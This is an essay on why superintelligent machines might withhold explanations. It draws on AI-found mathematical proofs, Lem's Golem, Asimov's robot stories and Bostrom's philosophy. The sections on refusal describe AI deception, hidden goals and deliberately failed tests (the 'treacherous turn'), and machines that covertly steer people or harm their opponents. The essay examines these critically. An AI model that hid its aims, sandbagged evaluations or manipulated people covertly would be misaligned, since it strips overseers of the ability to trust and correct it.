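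The result was useful from the first day, even though nobody could follow the argument. Mathematicians had spent decades proving theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and those theorems now hold unconditionally. Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers in 1976, but he could guarantee its answers only by assuming the generalized hypothesis. Eric Bach later showed that, on this assumption, a hundred-digit number needs at most about 106,000 trials. That guarantee no longer depends on an assumption. Other methods could already test primes without the hypothesis, but many other results that relied on it had no such substitute.

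Golem's premise therefore conflates two things that people might be unable to connect to what they know: an answer and the reasons for it. On 20 November, mathematicians could not connect the reasons for the Riemann hypothesis to much of what they knew. But they had been connecting the hypothesis itself to the rest of mathematics for more than a century, which was enough to make the answer useful.

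### What mathematicians have learned from it

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on formal proof, said that week, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes him alongside Terence Tao, who had argued in a lecture that summer that mathematicians should give less credit for being first and more for "proof digestion". Tao uses the term for explaining a result, refereeing it and eventually finding its "right proof rather than its first proof".

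Work on understanding the proof began at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into one very hard estimate and two steps that mathematicians understand well. The estimate limits the size of certain sums over the prime numbers. A zero of the zeta function on one side of the critical line would eventually push those sums past the limit, so there can be no zeros on that side. A known symmetry of the function rules them out on the other side too.

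Mathematicians can explain how the hypothesis follows from the ceiling, but they have much more trouble explaining why the ceiling holds. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen separate hypotheses in classical language but does not prove any of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that builds on Rubinstein's guide and a simplification by a mathematician named Sernau, but Holtz states that the derivation leaves out the crucial arithmetic bound.

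Some of the ideas behind the bound are understood, however. Alpöge says the argument descends from one by Sergei Stepanov, who dealt with a simpler analogue of the hypothesis that has polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method depends on how many times a polynomial vanishes at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Claude instead used a long chain of theta lifts, each a known operation that turns one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the primes up to a million, the chain has about a thousand links. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

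Hundreds of people crowded into a theatre in Cambridge on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne lecture on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede say that what Alpöge released should not count as a proof, because a proof has to be something people can share, make sense of and gain insight from. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof". By their definition, mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but do not yet have a proof of it, and Miller's test works just as well whichever definition is used. But they are right that insight has a value separate from correctness, and that a correct file can provide very little of it.

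The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the solution. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the proof an event of "enormous historic significance" and says the journey from there to "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. The prize rules require both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

Grant Sanderson, who makes popular films about mathematics, would like to reward that second stage more directly. Proofs used to be a fair sign of understanding, but Sanderson (2026) argues in *If math is more than proof* that they no longer are. He proposes giving academic credit for a new and compelling "motivated explanation", much as mathematicians have traditionally given it for solving an open problem.

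### Five pages

A machine's proof can be short and clear. On 2 December, less than two weeks after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic released a paper in which an internal version of Claude settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is about operators, which are rules for moving the points of a space in a consistent way. In ordinary three-dimensional space, a rotation about an axis moves nearly everything but keeps the points of the axis on it. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every well-behaved operator on Hilbert space, which has infinitely many dimensions, must also keep some smaller part of the space within itself.

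Claude solved the invariant subspace problem in the negative by constructing an operator that has no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, contrasts the paper's five pages with a century of research. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) found that the formal version of the proof passes three independent proof-checking kernels. Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved its presentation before the release.

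The length of a proof depends partly on what it has to show. One exception is enough to refute a general rule, whereas a proof of the Riemann hypothesis must cover infinitely many zeros. Length also depends on what readers already know. In the formal version, the theorems rest on 55,855 definitions and earlier results. Five pages are enough for specialists because they learned most of this material as students. A reader without that training would need several years of courses first.

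That supports a milder version of Golem's premise, in which people understand new knowledge by connecting it to what they already know, but not the idea that a stronger mind's discoveries must be hard to connect. Two proofs from the same company's models, twelve days apart, were at opposite extremes in how easily people could connect them to existing knowledge.

### Teaching grandmasters

Claude learned its mathematics from human writing, so humans can perhaps be expected to recover some of its ideas. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, is closer to an alien mind in this respect. It was given the rules but no human games, and it became far stronger than any person by playing against itself.

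In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues studied whether people could learn concepts from AlphaZero. They searched the program's internal activity for patterns associated with choosing a strong plan over a weaker one, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if a weaker network played better in the relevant positions after studying examples of it, and if the concept contained something missing from human games.

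The team then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They tried to solve chess puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and then tried new puzzles that drew on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

The study had only four players, and all of them received the teaching, so there was no comparison group. Some of their improvement may have come from getting used to that kind of puzzle. Still, the new puzzles were the right sort of test, because they used different positions, so just memorizing AlphaZero's moves would not have helped.

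The researchers gave the grandmasters no explanation in words, so the grandmasters had to learn from examples. The study also gives little evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire, because the team had already discarded every concept it could not teach to another machine. The discarded concepts probably included whatever Golem would have called incommunicable, along with a great deal of noise.

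A much larger study of the board game Go supports the same conclusion. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. Players made markedly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived, and they also began to try more moves that nobody had played before.

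### Checking without ever knowing

In the second game of its 2016 Go match against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move, the 37th of the game, that commentators took for a mistake. The move was strong, and AlphaGo won. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that mathematics has now had its own move 37.

Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, uses the move to argue that people will often be able to check a superintelligence's results but never know why they hold. Li calls this the "Check-but-never-Know" asymmetry, and reasons as follows:

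1. Thinking uses energy, so any physical mind can handle only a limited amount of complexity in one step.
2. To understand a move, a mind must break it down into steps that each fall within its limit.
3. A mind with a much higher limit can find moves that do not break down into steps small enough for humans.
4. Seeing that a move has won the game takes hardly any thought at all.
5. So people can confirm that such a move works, and even memorize it, without understanding it.

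The physical part of the argument is much weaker than it looks. Li derives the limit from Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. By Li's formula, a brain running on 20 watts at body temperature could process about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. The 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, at fifty characters a line, come to about 7 × 10⁹ bits, so a person could take in the whole proof a trillion times in one second. People cannot do this, so the limit must come from something about brains other than their energy supply.

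That leaves the third step, and Li does not show that any actual move is impossible to break down. Move 37 is a poor candidate because professionals later worked out its purpose and began to play similar moves. AlphaGo had given up more territory near the edge of the board than tradition allowed, in return for influence over the centre. Li's conclusion would follow for a strategy that had no shorter description, but the machine would have no shorter description of it either, as with Yampolskiy's counting argument.

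### Certificates and demonstrations

The mathematician Alexander Gamburd worries instead about what people will agree to accept. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) was a response to an earlier machine proof. On 8 September OpenAI announced that some ten thousand AI agents had taken 88 hours to show that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. The proof consisted of 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean, and as far as Gamburd knew, no human had read it all.

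Gamburd distinguishes a demonstration, which shows somebody why a theorem is true, from a certificate, which only makes it certain. For three centuries mathematicians hardly needed the distinction, because the only way to make a theorem certain was to show a person why it was true. He borrows a comparison from the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin, who says that being dropped on the summit of Everest by helicopter is rather different from climbing it.

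Gamburd calls a statement "revealed" if it is certifiably true, beyond the understanding of the people who believe it, and believed on the authority of its certifier. Medieval articles of faith fit this definition, and he fears that theorems soon will too. Mathematicians would then become a kind of clergy, asking a machine questions and interpreting its answers for everyone else. The scientists in Chiang's story live in a very similar way.

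He considers the objection that mathematicians already rely on many results they have never checked. He answers that this trust is like accepting a promissory note, because the proof exists and anyone with the right training could examine it. Accepting a proof that nobody could ever read would instead be an act of faith.

The Riemann proof came two months later and at first fell somewhere between the two. A determined reader could have got through it in twelve years, though probably nobody would have tried. Five days later, reading it would have taken three weeks. Rubinstein, Holtz and others have since worked through parts of it, but not yet the central estimate, which matters most.

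Shortening alone does not meet Gamburd's objection, because a short certificate is still not a demonstration. Some computer-found proofs in algebra are only a few dozen lines long and remain baffling. Shortening does help by bringing a demonstration within reach. Gamburd mentions a better sign that a demonstration has been found. Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on the fluid equations with Alpöge and with some help from machines, explained the main ideas of that earlier work to Tao over the telephone in half an hour. Nobody seems to have done this yet for the central estimate.

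Gamburd also overstates the role of authority when he says that people would have to trust the proof checker and the company that owns the AI. Nobody has to trust Anthropic to believe the Riemann hypothesis. People can check the work themselves, which they can't do with an article of faith. Rubinstein published his scripts so that anyone with enough computing power can repeat his checks, and a proof checker's kernel is small enough for a person to read.

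Gamburd describes a test by the number theorist Peter Sarnak, who would give a machine a great conjecture but no access to human theories, much as AlphaZero had no access to human games. Sarnak expects the machine to fail. If it succeeded, he says, mathematicians would know that important statements were true without understanding why, and would have to rethink what mathematics is.

Neither of Claude's proofs was a test of that kind. The Riemann proof uses many theories that people invented, which is largely why people can follow it. A proof built from a machine's own concepts might be much harder to shorten and teach. The chess study is the nearest thing to evidence on this, and it suggests that people could learn some of those concepts but doesn't establish how many.

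Rubinstein could write his guide, and others could cut the proof from 17 million lines to 76,000, because Alpöge had released all of it and AI systems were willing to help explain it. If Claude had offered only a zero-knowledge proof, mathematicians could have been just as sure that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but they would have had no full proof to explain or shorten.

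## Why a machine that could explain might refuse

A superintelligence that could explain most of what it knows to anyone willing to study might still refuse. It might think the truth would hurt people, have no interest in them, or have something to hide. These reasons could apply even if translation destroyed very little, unlike the one in Golem's fifth premise, which is that a higher mind will be inclined to silence once it understands how much translation destroys.

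### A robot that reads minds

Isaac Asimov's story "Liar!" (1941) is about Herbie, a robot that can read minds because of a manufacturing mistake. Only four people at the company that built it know this, and they want to find out which of the 75,234 steps in making its brain went wrong, but they also ask it about other things. Herbie tells Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, that Milton Ashe, the younger colleague she secretly loves, loves her too. It tells Peter Bogert, an ambitious mathematician, that the director, Alfred Lanning, has resigned and that Bogert will succeed him.

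Neither statement is true. Calvin works out what Herbie has been doing when Ashe mentions that he is about to marry someone else. *Runaround* (Asimov, 1942) first set out the Three Laws of Robotics explicitly, but the robots in "Liar!" already obey the first, which forbids them to injure people or, by doing nothing, let them come to harm. For most robots this means physical harm. Herbie can also see disappointment and wounded pride, so it tells everyone what they hope to hear.

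This works only with one person at a time. When Bogert and Lanning arrive together and demand to know whether Lanning has resigned, either answer will hurt one of them, so Herbie says nothing. Calvin then asks what went wrong in Herbie's assembly. Herbie knows, but it can see that the two men would feel humiliated to get the answer from a machine, even though they say they want it. Calvin tells Herbie over and over that both speaking and keeping quiet will hurt them, until it screams and collapses.

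The robot in Asimov's *Runaround* gets into a milder version of the same trap. Its orders send it towards a pool of selenium on Mercury, but a strong drive to protect itself sends it back, so it keeps circling.

Herbie's silence about its assembly is a borderline case of withholding. The robot must obey the First Law, but the law does not mention secrets. Herbie itself judges that the answer would hurt these men, and it would tell them if it came to believe they would be glad to hear it. Its silence is therefore closer to withholding than that of the robot in *The City and the Stars*, whose master had forbidden it to give out information.

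### From "do no harm" to "do not tell"

Spelled out, the reasoning that leads from Herbie's law to its silence is this:

1. A machine must not harm people or let them come to harm.
2. Distress is a kind of harm.
3. Hearing a certain truth would distress them.
4. Not hearing it would harm them less.
5. So the machine must not tell them.

Herbie goes wrong at the fourth step. Its lie makes Calvin happy for a short time and then hurts her far more than the truth would have. Bogert, sure of his promotion, insults Lanning to his face. Herbie knows exactly what people feel now but seems unable to predict how they will feel a week later. A robot with better foresight would have lied less, so in this case more intelligence would have led to more honesty.

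Doctors used to reason in much the same way. In Donald Oken's survey of Chicago doctors, published in 1961, about 90 per cent preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. When Dennis Novack and colleagues repeated the survey in 1979, 97 per cent preferred to tell them. Treatment had improved by then, but doctors, though no more intelligent than before, had also come to give more weight to what patients lose by not knowing, such as the chance to settle their affairs.

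The argument is much stronger when the truth would be dangerous as well as upsetting. A machine that worked out how to make a deadly virus in an ordinary kitchen would have an excellent reason to withhold the method. Golem seems to follow a rule of this kind, since Lem has it say that it fulfils its listeners' wishes "to the limit of harm—but no further".

This reason covers only dangerous knowledge, however, and the machine could still say that it was keeping something back and why. The First Law would also require a protective machine to tell people a great deal, because it forbids a robot to let people come to harm by doing nothing. A robot that knew how to cure malaria, for example, would break the law by keeping quiet.

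### "The matter admits of no explanation"

The machines in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) look much further ahead than Herbie. In the story, as retold by Deseret News (2026), supercomputers called the Machines manage the world economy in 2052 and have ended famine and unemployment. Then small things go wrong. The steel industry makes 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a mercury mine in Spain falls behind. Deseret News describes the Machines as "starting to glitch", which is also how it looks to Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government.

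Byerley cannot have the Machines checked because mathematicians designed them in ten stages, using each computer to help work out the next, and no human can now follow the result. So he asks a Machine to explain the surplus steel, and it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation."

He then tours the world's four regions and discovers that many of the people behind the failures belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He concludes that they are ignoring instructions in order to discredit the Machines. Calvin thinks the Machines are causing the failures themselves. They know which managers disobey and by how much, so they can allow for it in their instructions, and each failure reduces an opponent's power. A factory owner ends up as an engineer in a rival's plant, and the man in charge of the canal resigns. Calvin thinks the Machines apply the First Law to humanity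 as a whole, and that nothing would harm humanity more than losing them.

She also notices that the Machine refused to admit an explanation but did not say that there was none. People would be unhappy to learn that machines were steering them, and their pride would suffer, so the Machines must not tell them.

In a second, different argument, Calvin says that nobody knows what would be best for humanity in the long run. It might be a simple farming life with far fewer people, and anyone who saw that coming would fight it out of prejudice, so the Machines had better move toward it without saying so. This silence protects the plan, but it protects people only if the plan is good, and a machine with a terrible plan would have the same reason to keep quiet.

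The best objection to both arguments is that not knowing who governs you is itself a harm, and a worse one than hurt pride. People cannot argue against or correct a decision if they do not know that anyone has made it. Byerley comes close to saying this when he protests that mankind "has lost its own say in its future". Calvin replies that it never had any, because people have always been at the mercy of the weather, the fortunes of war and economic forces they did not understand.

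Her reply addresses the loss of control but not the secrecy. Nothing is deliberately hidden from people who study the weather, and those who understood it have sometimes been able to protect themselves, for example by building a sea wall. The Machines would notice any similar attempt to counter them and quietly defeat it.

The story also shows the harm their silence does, although neither character remarks on it. Because the Machines have not explained themselves, Byerley plans to outlaw the Society, remove its members from every responsible post and make applicants for senior jobs swear they are not members. He admits that this would mean giving up some civil liberties. Calvin predicts that the Machines will frustrate his plan, but a short, true answer would have made that unnecessary. The truth does little damage once the two of them have guessed it. Byerley finds it horrible, and Calvin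 thinks it may be wonderful.

### People as flies

Herbie and the Machines keep quiet because their First Law makes them care what happens to people. Popp, who wrote the afterword to Golem's lectures, believes that Honest Annie does not care at all. His evidence is what happened to the terrorists who planned to destroy both machines by sending a truck full of dynamite into the car park under the building. On the first attempt the truck's brakes jammed, and on the second its radio steering failed. Then the two people in charge caught meningitis, a fire injured their replacements, and the dynamite blew up during loading, killing four of the group. Each accident happened farther from the machines than the one before.

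Popp cannot prove that Annie was responsible, but he thinks so. In the afterword, he compares Annie to a man bothered by flies at his desk. The man chases them away, and if they keep coming back he gets up and swats them, because "it is not man's habit to go into the motives of flies". Annie left people alone as long as they left it alone, and did not care whether they realized what was stopping them.

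World of Weird Things' *when machines won’t need us anymore* predicts something similar for any real superintelligence. It would find our rules arbitrary and our questions inane, and we would matter to it about as much as ants do to us, so it would retreat into a virtual universe of its own rather than attack or rule people. The post presents this as the most likely result of building a mind far beyond ours. It also raises the question of how the machine's makers, who may be ready for an angry or a kind god, would cope with one that ignored them.

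Golem also mocks people who expect attention from superior minds. It says that those who listen for radio messages from other stars assume that richer minds ought to send knowledge to poorer ones, and that this knowledge will be readable and safe to use. In Golem's view, the listeners credit the senders with the virtues they most lack themselves. This is a fair point, since nobody has shown that intelligence makes a mind generous.

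But the comparison with flies is flawed, because flies cannot understand a warning. If they could, most of us would tell them to go away before we swatted them, just as we usually ask noisy neighbours to turn down their music rather than attack them. After the first truck, one sentence from Annie to the guards would probably have made the other four accidents unnecessary. If Popp is right about the accidents, Annie could not talk to people, had some reason not to, or cared so little that it did not even choose the easier method.

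### What an hour of talk costs

Talking takes Golem little effort, so indifference is not a good explanation for its silence. According to the instructions for visitors, Golem can compose an hour-long speech in a few seconds, store it, and deliver it at human speed. Usually only between a tenth and a hundredth of the machine is present at a session. The rest works on its own problems or helps other research groups through some of its 90 outlets.

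Suppose Golem takes four seconds to compose an hour-long speech and uses a hundredth of its capacity to do so. That equals 0.04 seconds of its full attention, or about one part in 90,000 of the hour. The same share of a person's sixteen-hour day is about two-thirds of a second.

Talking to humans might take Annie more effort than it takes Golem, because Annie is further above human intelligence. Golem tells its audience that learning to use visual images took it much more effort than learning abstract thought. Annie would presumably have even more to learn, but it would have to do most of that work only once. It could also build a small interpreter, a machine about as clever as Golem, to answer the questions.

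The effort is therefore too small to explain either machine's silence. Ease alone, however, is not a reason to do something. Most people could spare two-thirds of a second a day to greet the flies in the kitchen, but they don't, because they have nothing to gain by it and no particular wish to please the flies. Since talking takes the machines so little effort, even a very weak reason for it would be enough. A machine that never says anything to anyone must have either no reason to speak or a reason against speaking that is unrelated to effort.

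It is hard for a machine to have no reason at all to talk to people, since even a mild liking for them would be a reason. So would curiosity, which Creve thinks is the one trait Golem shares with us. Golem says that its thoughts come back to it reflected in its listeners' minds, "usually to surprise me". People may no longer surprise Annie, since even Golem can often predict what a visitor will say. Annie would then have no reason to talk out of curiosity, but it would still have a reason if it wanted anything from people, even just to be left in peace.

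### Minds that keep talking

The Scottish writer Iain M. Banks wrote novels about the Culture, a rich and peaceful civilization in space where artificial intelligences called Minds run the ships and artificial worlds that people live on. The Minds are at least as far above people as Golem is, but they talk to them almost constantly. In *Look to Windward* (2000), one Mind looks after a ring-shaped world with billions of inhabitants and chats with any of them who want to, holding a vast number of conversations at once.

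The Minds have more interesting things to do than explain things to humans. In *Excession* (1996), they spend their free time inventing and exploring universes with different physical laws, which Banks calls Infinite Fun. World of Weird Things expects a superintelligence to disappear into a private universe much like these, but the Minds keep gossiping with their passengers while they explore, because they can easily do both.

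Minds bother with people because their builders, by this time usually other Minds, give them something of the Culture's own character. A Mind therefore tends to be fond of people and proud of looking after them well. *Look to Windward* also mentions civilizations that tried to build perfect minds, free of their makers' prejudices, and every one of those minds promptly left the ordinary universe for a higher form of existence. In Banks's books, then, a machine's willingness to stay and talk depends on what its makers put into it, not on its intelligence.

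The Culture novels show that the idea of a vastly superior machine that enjoys human company is not contradictory, and it is easier to believe because talking takes a Mind little effort. But the Minds are only one writer's invention, and a silent one would have been much less fun to write about.

The Minds also keep secrets. In *Excession*, a huge ship called the *Sleeper Service* seems to have lost interest in society and has withdrawn to pursue a hobby, arranging its sleeping passengers in scenes from famous battles. It is actually building a secret fleet of warships, and its allies intended others to mistake its reserve for indifference.

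### Pretending to cooperate

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given the best-known argument that a machine might hide its intentions. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he calls the moment when it stops hiding them the "treacherous turn". The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A machine has a goal that its makers would not accept.
2. It is more likely to achieve that goal if it keeps running and nobody changes the goal.
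3. If its makers found out, they would switch it off or change it.
4. While it is weak, it could not stop them.
5. So, if it understands all this, it will cooperate until it is strong enough to do without their consent.

The makers would then learn very little from good behaviour during testing, because a machine would behave the same way whether or not its goals were acceptable. Bostrom adds that the machine might hide its abilities as well as its aims, for instance by deliberately failing some of the harder tests, a form of withholding that would look exactly like ignorance.

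Golem's early behavior fits most of this pattern. It kept quiet about rebuilding itself, and made its remark about Daedalus only when it no longer had anything to fear from explaining. It departed from the pattern at the end by not using its freedom against anyone, and Creve says it has no interest in power. So a machine that expects people to interfere may hide its plans from them without meaning them any harm.

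The deception in Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* (1989) and its sequels is on a much larger scale. A community of artificial intelligences called the TechnoCore declared its independence from humans centuries ago but still advises their government, through representatives who are polite, well informed and always available. It also supplies the portals people use to step from one planet to another. In *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), the characters learn that the TechnoCore has been using the brains of people who pass through the portals for its own computing, and that it arranged the war on which it is advising the government.

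The example of these advisers suggests that concealment is a poor explanation for silence, because silence attracts attention. Annie's silence led to plans for an FBI inquiry, and after the story reached the newspapers, someone in the Pentagon sent a detachment to dismantle both Annie and Golem. Both survived because the guards refused to let the detachment in and a few members of Congress later took the machines' side. If Annie had wanted to avoid suspicion, it would have done better to keep producing competent, unremarkable war plans.

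Popp reasons similarly about the terrorists. He is sure that Golem did not cause their accidents, because if it had, it would have acted so subtly that they would never have suspected anything.

Asimov's story "Little Lost Robot" (1947) makes the advantage of talking even plainer. A robot with a weakened First Law hides in a ship's cargo of 62 robots that look exactly like it. The investigators ask all 63 whether they are the missing one. All of them say no, and one is lying. If it had refused to answer, they would have found it immediately.

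Saying nothing is sometimes safer. A suspect may refuse to answer questions because every statement gives the police something to check, but a superintelligence should be much better than a human suspect at keeping its statements consistent. A machine might also pretend to be broken so that people would leave it alone. This more or less worked for Annie, which ended up safely at MIT, but it was a reckless plan because someone had tried to have Annie taken apart first. If Annie was already too powerful for that to matter, it had little reason to hide.

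### Silence under orders

The lost robot hid because an engineer had lost his temper and told it to get lost, and it obeyed him literally. Its makers had also forbidden it to tell unauthorized people about its weakened First Law. HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* is similarly under orders to hide the purpose of the voyage.

When a machine refuses because it was ordered to, the motive, whether protection or concealment, belongs to whoever gave the order, and the machine's superior intelligence is not needed to explain it.

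### Intelligence and goals

Which of these motives would a machine have simply because it was intelligent? Bostrom thinks that intelligence does not determine what a mind wants. Under his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine could care only about making as many paper clips as possible.

If that is right, intelligence alone cannot lead a machine to protect people by withholding what it knows. The machine also has to want people to be well and have a view about whether ignorance is good for them. The surveys of doctors suggest that people of similar intelligence can reach opposite conclusions about that.

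Indifference might be more common, because presumably many more possible goals leave people out than include them. But a machine that doesn't care about people's welfare can still care about what they can do. The paper-clip maker would not care whether anyone was happy, but people own steel and can switch machines off, so it would have good reasons to bargain with them, reassure them or lie to them. Lasting silence makes sense only for a machine that people can neither help nor hinder. Annie may be one of the few such machines in fiction, because it makes its own electricity and can deal with truckloads of dynamite at a distance.

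Of the motives for refusing, concealment comes closest to following from intelligence alone, because a machine with almost any goal will do better if nobody interferes with it. But concealment also depends on the machine's circumstances. If its makers share its goals, it has nothing to hide from them, and if they cannot stop it, it does not need to hide. A clever machine with something to hide would also usually keep talking rather than refuse to explain.

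Golem would reject the idea that a mind as intelligent as itself could want just anything. It says that it has no duties it cannot give up, no heritage to look after and no feelings to satisfy, and asks what else it can be "but a philosopher on the attack". Other machines in Lem's book develop the same way. Supermaster, which a different company built for the army, also preferred philosophy to war. Perhaps any clever enough mind without instincts ends up wanting only to understand the world. Banks's perfect minds, which leave as soon as someone builds them, would also fit that guess.

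But wanting to understand the world is also a goal, and a machine can be very good at thinking without having it. A chess program, for example, can play well without being curious about chess. Even if all higher minds did become philosophers, this would not make them silent. Golem was already a philosopher when it arrived at MIT, and it lectured there for six years.

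## What people can infer from a machine's silence

People facing a silent machine know only that it has stopped talking, and they have to infer why. It may have left, broken down or decided not to answer, and all three can look the same from outside.

Golem's story ends with this problem unsolved, and so does Robert A. Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966). In the novel, a computer called Mike runs much of the Moon's machinery. Only three people know that it has become conscious. Mike helps them organize a revolt against Earth and calls one of them, the technician Mannie, its best friend. Earth's ships bomb the Moon just before giving up. Afterwards, Mannie dials Mike's private number and gets the signal for a number that does not exist. He goes to the computer and can see nothing wrong with it. It still answers typed questions as well as any computer, but it never talks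 to him again.

Mannie wonders whether Mike lost consciousness because the bombs cut off too many of its outlying parts. But engineers repaired the damage long ago, and Mike did not wake up. Mannie also wonders whether Mike is hiding out of fear, but rejects this because Mike was never afraid of anything. He says he knows Mike is dead, then says a few lines later that it can't really be dead.

Some readers think Mike is only playing dumb, so that the Moon's new government will learn to manage without it. The novel gives this reading some support, because Mike has done something similar before. It invented a human leader for the revolt, Adam Selene, played him over the telephone and on video, and faked his death once the rebels no longer needed him.

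### Working out the odds

Suppose people think Golem is four times as likely to have broken down as to have left for good. Golem would be silent in either case, so its silence doesn't change those odds.

A clue changes the odds only if it is more likely under one explanation than under the other. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that Golem left rather than broke down, and that a power surge like the one on its final night is five times as likely if it left. The surge then raises the odds of departure from 1:4 to 5:4, a probability of about 56 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, because there are no past cases from which to estimate real ones.

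Much of the disagreement about Golem's end is about that factor of five. In Lem's story, Popp and his colleagues conclude that the surge was neither an accident nor a defect, because by one calculation the two machines had used the same amount of power. Someone who thinks that failing machines often draw a lot of power would use a factor of one instead, which would leave the odds unchanged. Popp also cannot multiply by five for the surge and then again for the equal amounts, because the equal amounts are a detail of the surge. Whether the amounts were equal also depends on how much power Annie had been making for itself.

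Golem may also have arranged the evidence. Most of the experts who examined the machines thought the damage was deliberate. If they were right, Golem did not just break down, since a sudden failure would have left it no time to plant the damage. But people still can't tell from the damage whether Golem departed or refused to speak, because it could have left the same traces in both cases.

The length of a silence can also be a clue. Suppose a machine that is refusing to talk has a one in ten chance each year of changing its mind. It then has about a 12 per cent chance of staying silent for twenty years. A machine that has broken down beyond repair is certain to stay silent, so twenty years of silence is about eight times as likely from a broken machine as from one that is refusing. The length of the silence does not help to distinguish a broken machine from one that means to refuse forever.

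The terrorists in Lem's book thought Golem was faking, but they did not agree on how long a pretense should last. By the fifth month, some wanted to disband, while others wanted to make sure both machines were finished by forcing the government to dismantle them.

Popp has one clue that Golem is not refusing to speak. While Golem was working, billions of flashes ran constantly through its light conductors. When he visits again years later, they are as dull as dirty ice. A mind still thinking in there would presumably need them, unless it had found another way to think.

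Mike's computer still works, which is evidence against serious hardware damage but doesn't rule out every kind of damage. Repairing the circuits may not have restored whatever made it Mike. Mannie could dial the number again, but he has not risked it for a long time. After so many unanswered calls, he would learn almost nothing from another unless Mike answered, which would show that he was still there.

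### The silence of God

In its last lecture, Golem tells its audience that they have exchanged "the Silentium Dei for the Silentium Universi", the silence of God for the silence of the universe. They now wait for word from the stars instead of from God. Philosophers of religion have studied God's silence in detail, and some of their reasoning also applies to machines.

One argument against God's existence begins with terrible suffering, such as a fawn burning to death in a forest fire. Nobody can think of a good reason for God to allow this, so there is probably no such reason, and therefore no God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* explains a reply that the philosopher Stephen Wykstra published in 1984. Wykstra argued that failing to see a reason counts against there being one only if we would expect to see it if it were there.

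The encyclopedia illustrates this with a doctor who drops a needle on the floor, looks at it and declares it free of germs. The doctor isn't justified in saying so, because a contaminated needle would look the same.

The philosopher Justin McBrayer objects that much ordinary evidence would fail a test like Wykstra's. Someone who posts a letter, for example, has good reason to believe it will arrive, even though everything they can see would be the same if it were going to get lost. In *Foundations of skeptical theism*, Wykstra and Perrine defend the test by restating it in terms of conditional probabilities, which makes it similar to the rule about odds. Failing to see something is evidence of its absence only to the extent that the failure would be less likely if the thing were there.

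Wykstra argues that God's reasons would probably be invisible to us, comparing people to a baby who cannot judge its parents' plans for its life. Similarly, a beginner at chess knows that a grandmaster wants to win but often cannot see how a particular move will help.

Critics of Golem's last lecture complain that it dwells on trivial details at the start and rushes through the most important subjects at the end, and television commentators conclude that Golem was already falling apart. According to Popp, the lecture was uneven because Golem was sometimes speaking to the whole audience and sometimes only to Creve, continuing an argument the two had been having in private at night. The critics could not have known this, because only a few people knew about those conversations.

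But Wykstra's condition does not show that a hidden reason exists. A malfunctioning machine might also give a badly organized lecture. Someone who could not have seen a reason for the poor organization, even if there was one, should not conclude either that Golem was broken or that it was being profound.

### What a loving parent would do

A parent cannot explain a vaccination to a baby, but can hold the baby's hand. The philosopher William Rowe used this kind of point to turn Wykstra's parent analogy against him. He argued that if God had reasons for our suffering that we could not understand, we would at least expect God to tell us so or to comfort us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hiddenness of God* describes this as an indirect way of finding out about reasons. We may be well placed to notice that the reassurance is missing even if we cannot see the reasons themselves.

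J. L. Schellenberg built a whole argument on missing contact, in a 1993 book. Schellenberg (2005), in *The hiddenness argument revisited (I)*, replies to critics whose objections he considers irrelevant to it. In a slightly shortened form, it is:

1. If God exists, God loves everyone perfectly.
2. Someone who loves perfectly is always open to a relationship with anybody capable of one.
3. Nobody can have such a relationship without believing that the other party exists.
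4. So if God exists, everyone capable of the relationship believes in God, apart from those who resist it.
5. But some people do not believe and are not resisting. Schellenberg's examples include people who have lost their faith and would love to have it back.
6. So God does not exist.

In another essay, Schellenberg imagines a child playing hide-and-seek with his mother in the woods. She does not come to find him, and as it gets dark he calls for her again and again but hears nothing. The child can conclude that she is probably not there without understanding anything about her plans.

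Wykstra's supporters can reply that the silence may serve some good we do not know about. This reply is consistent, but it makes their position harder to test, because they could say the same of any silence, however long or cruel. *The parent analogy* (2016) raises a related objection, that the analogy should not lead people to expect the amount of inexplicable evil they encounter.

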